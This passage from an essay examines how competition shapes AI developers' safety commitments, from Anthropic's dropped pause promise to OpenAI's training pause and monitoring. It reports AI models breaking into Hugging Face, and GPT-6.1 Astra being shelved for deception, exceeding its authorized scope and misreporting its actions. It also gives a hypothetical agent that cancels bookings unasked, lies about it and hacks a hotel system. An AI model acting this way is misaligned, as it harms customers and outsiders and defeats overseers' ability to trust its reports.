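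Interchangeable models still played a part, because they make a pause more likely to put a developer behind its rivals. A developer with a three-month lead would fall behind during a six-month pause, even if nobody had cut prices, whereas one with a two-year lead would stay ahead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considered oversimplified but not wrong. He says many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises were worthless.

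Claude rose to the top of the App Store during the Pentagon dispute, only four days after Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the people who installed the app that weekend had probably never heard of the policy. Anthropic announced the change itself and newspapers covered it. Its share of users still kept growing, although Klein and Leffler expected customers to leave a seller that broke its promises. This growth is what one would expect if buyers pay little attention to safety that mostly protects other people.

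### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had made its own commitments depend on competitors ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

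A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if a rival's model already gives attackers what they want, OpenAI's strictest filters mostly inconvenience honest customers. But developers may respond to each other by weakening their safeguards. Suppose three developers each have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and one drops to 2. If the other two need only stay more protective than the worst, both could drop to 3. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

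The clause concerns what rivals release, so a price cut alone would not trigger it, but a free open-weight model might. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could have cited GLM-5.2, which had hacking capabilities and weak safeguards, as a reason to relax its requirements, though it is debatable whether the model was dangerous enough to count under OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI made its requirements stricter instead.

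### OpenAI pauses training

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also isolated the computers used for risky training more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring. A larger training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's later account. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

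OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If North had to monitor all its customers' requests this way, a batch that costs $2 to run would cost up to $2.40. In a Bertrand market, North lost every customer to South because of a safeguard that cost half as much.

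Because a model in training has no paying customers, these precautions mostly protected outsiders such as Hugging Face, along with OpenAI's own systems. This is therefore the clearest case of a developer spending heavily to protect third parties, and it counts against the claim that competition makes such spending impossible.

OpenAI's expensive decision to add new safeguards does not show that the market paid for them. The company had just suffered a very public failure and could expect closer attention from courts and governments if it had another. It said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though the incident had made them more urgent. Its written policy also played a role, since it required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. That policy was voluntary, and it could influence the decision only because OpenAI had not deleted it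 beforehand.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October. The model was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

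OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It reportedly did worse than the previous model on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, a selling point that OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorized behavior (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

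These faults would have hurt customers first. If the travel agency asks an agent to find cheaper hotels for a group, the agent might cancel the existing bookings without asking, then report that it only compared prices. The agency would pay for the mistake and might not discover it until the travelers arrive. An agent that refuses to accept being blocked could also harm outsiders. It might break into the hotel's booking system to finish the job, much as OpenAI's earlier models broke into Hugging Face.

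The decision benefits both groups, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that was dangerous only to strangers. It fits the view that developers protect buyers when failures would probably lose them sales. It also fits the view that reputation matters more when rivals offer similar products, since customers whose agents lied to them could easily switch to Claude or Gemini.

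OpenAI lost market share because of the delay, but the delay was short. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had enough access to money to bear the loss. A smaller developer close to running out of funds might have released the earlier model and hoped to fix it later.

The government may also have influenced the decision. The news came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, while technology companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

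OpenAI's leaders also seem to have become more worried about the technology itself. OpenAI quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" about rapid progress. On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. If that worry is sincere, OpenAI may have shelved the model regardless of what customers or officials wanted. Price competition does not explain this, because it would have pushed OpenAI to release the finished model and start earning back its cost.

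In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI now wants its rivals to share that burden through common standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written partly by AI, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Though they responded differently, both companies concluded that they could not go much further without a rule that binds everyone.

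### Anthropic's stock market filing

A stock market listing could add another pressure, because outside shareholders may object to spending that earns them nothing. Anthropic's October 26 filing describes a structure that limits this pressure by giving public shareholders almost no control. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders own a company that holds a share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

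This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to pay for third-party safety. With North's 20-cent margin, it could give up 2 cents to protect strangers without shareholders voting out its managers. But the voting structure doesn't require this, and it would also protect managers who cut safety. Shareholders who dislike the spending can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its next model.

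Eight months before it filed for a listing, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing rival developers and governments. Preparations for the listing may already have influenced the company, but the timing gives little support to this idea.

### The November statement

On November 18, shortly before the planned listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

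The charge is about a race for capability, and it would apply even if Anthropic earned a large profit on every sale.

The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index, since even the top grade was only a C+. A customer choosing among developers needs to know only which is safest, but people outside the sale need to know whether even that developer is safe enough. In its policy, Anthropic promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report, which the travel agency has no reason to read before renewing its contract.
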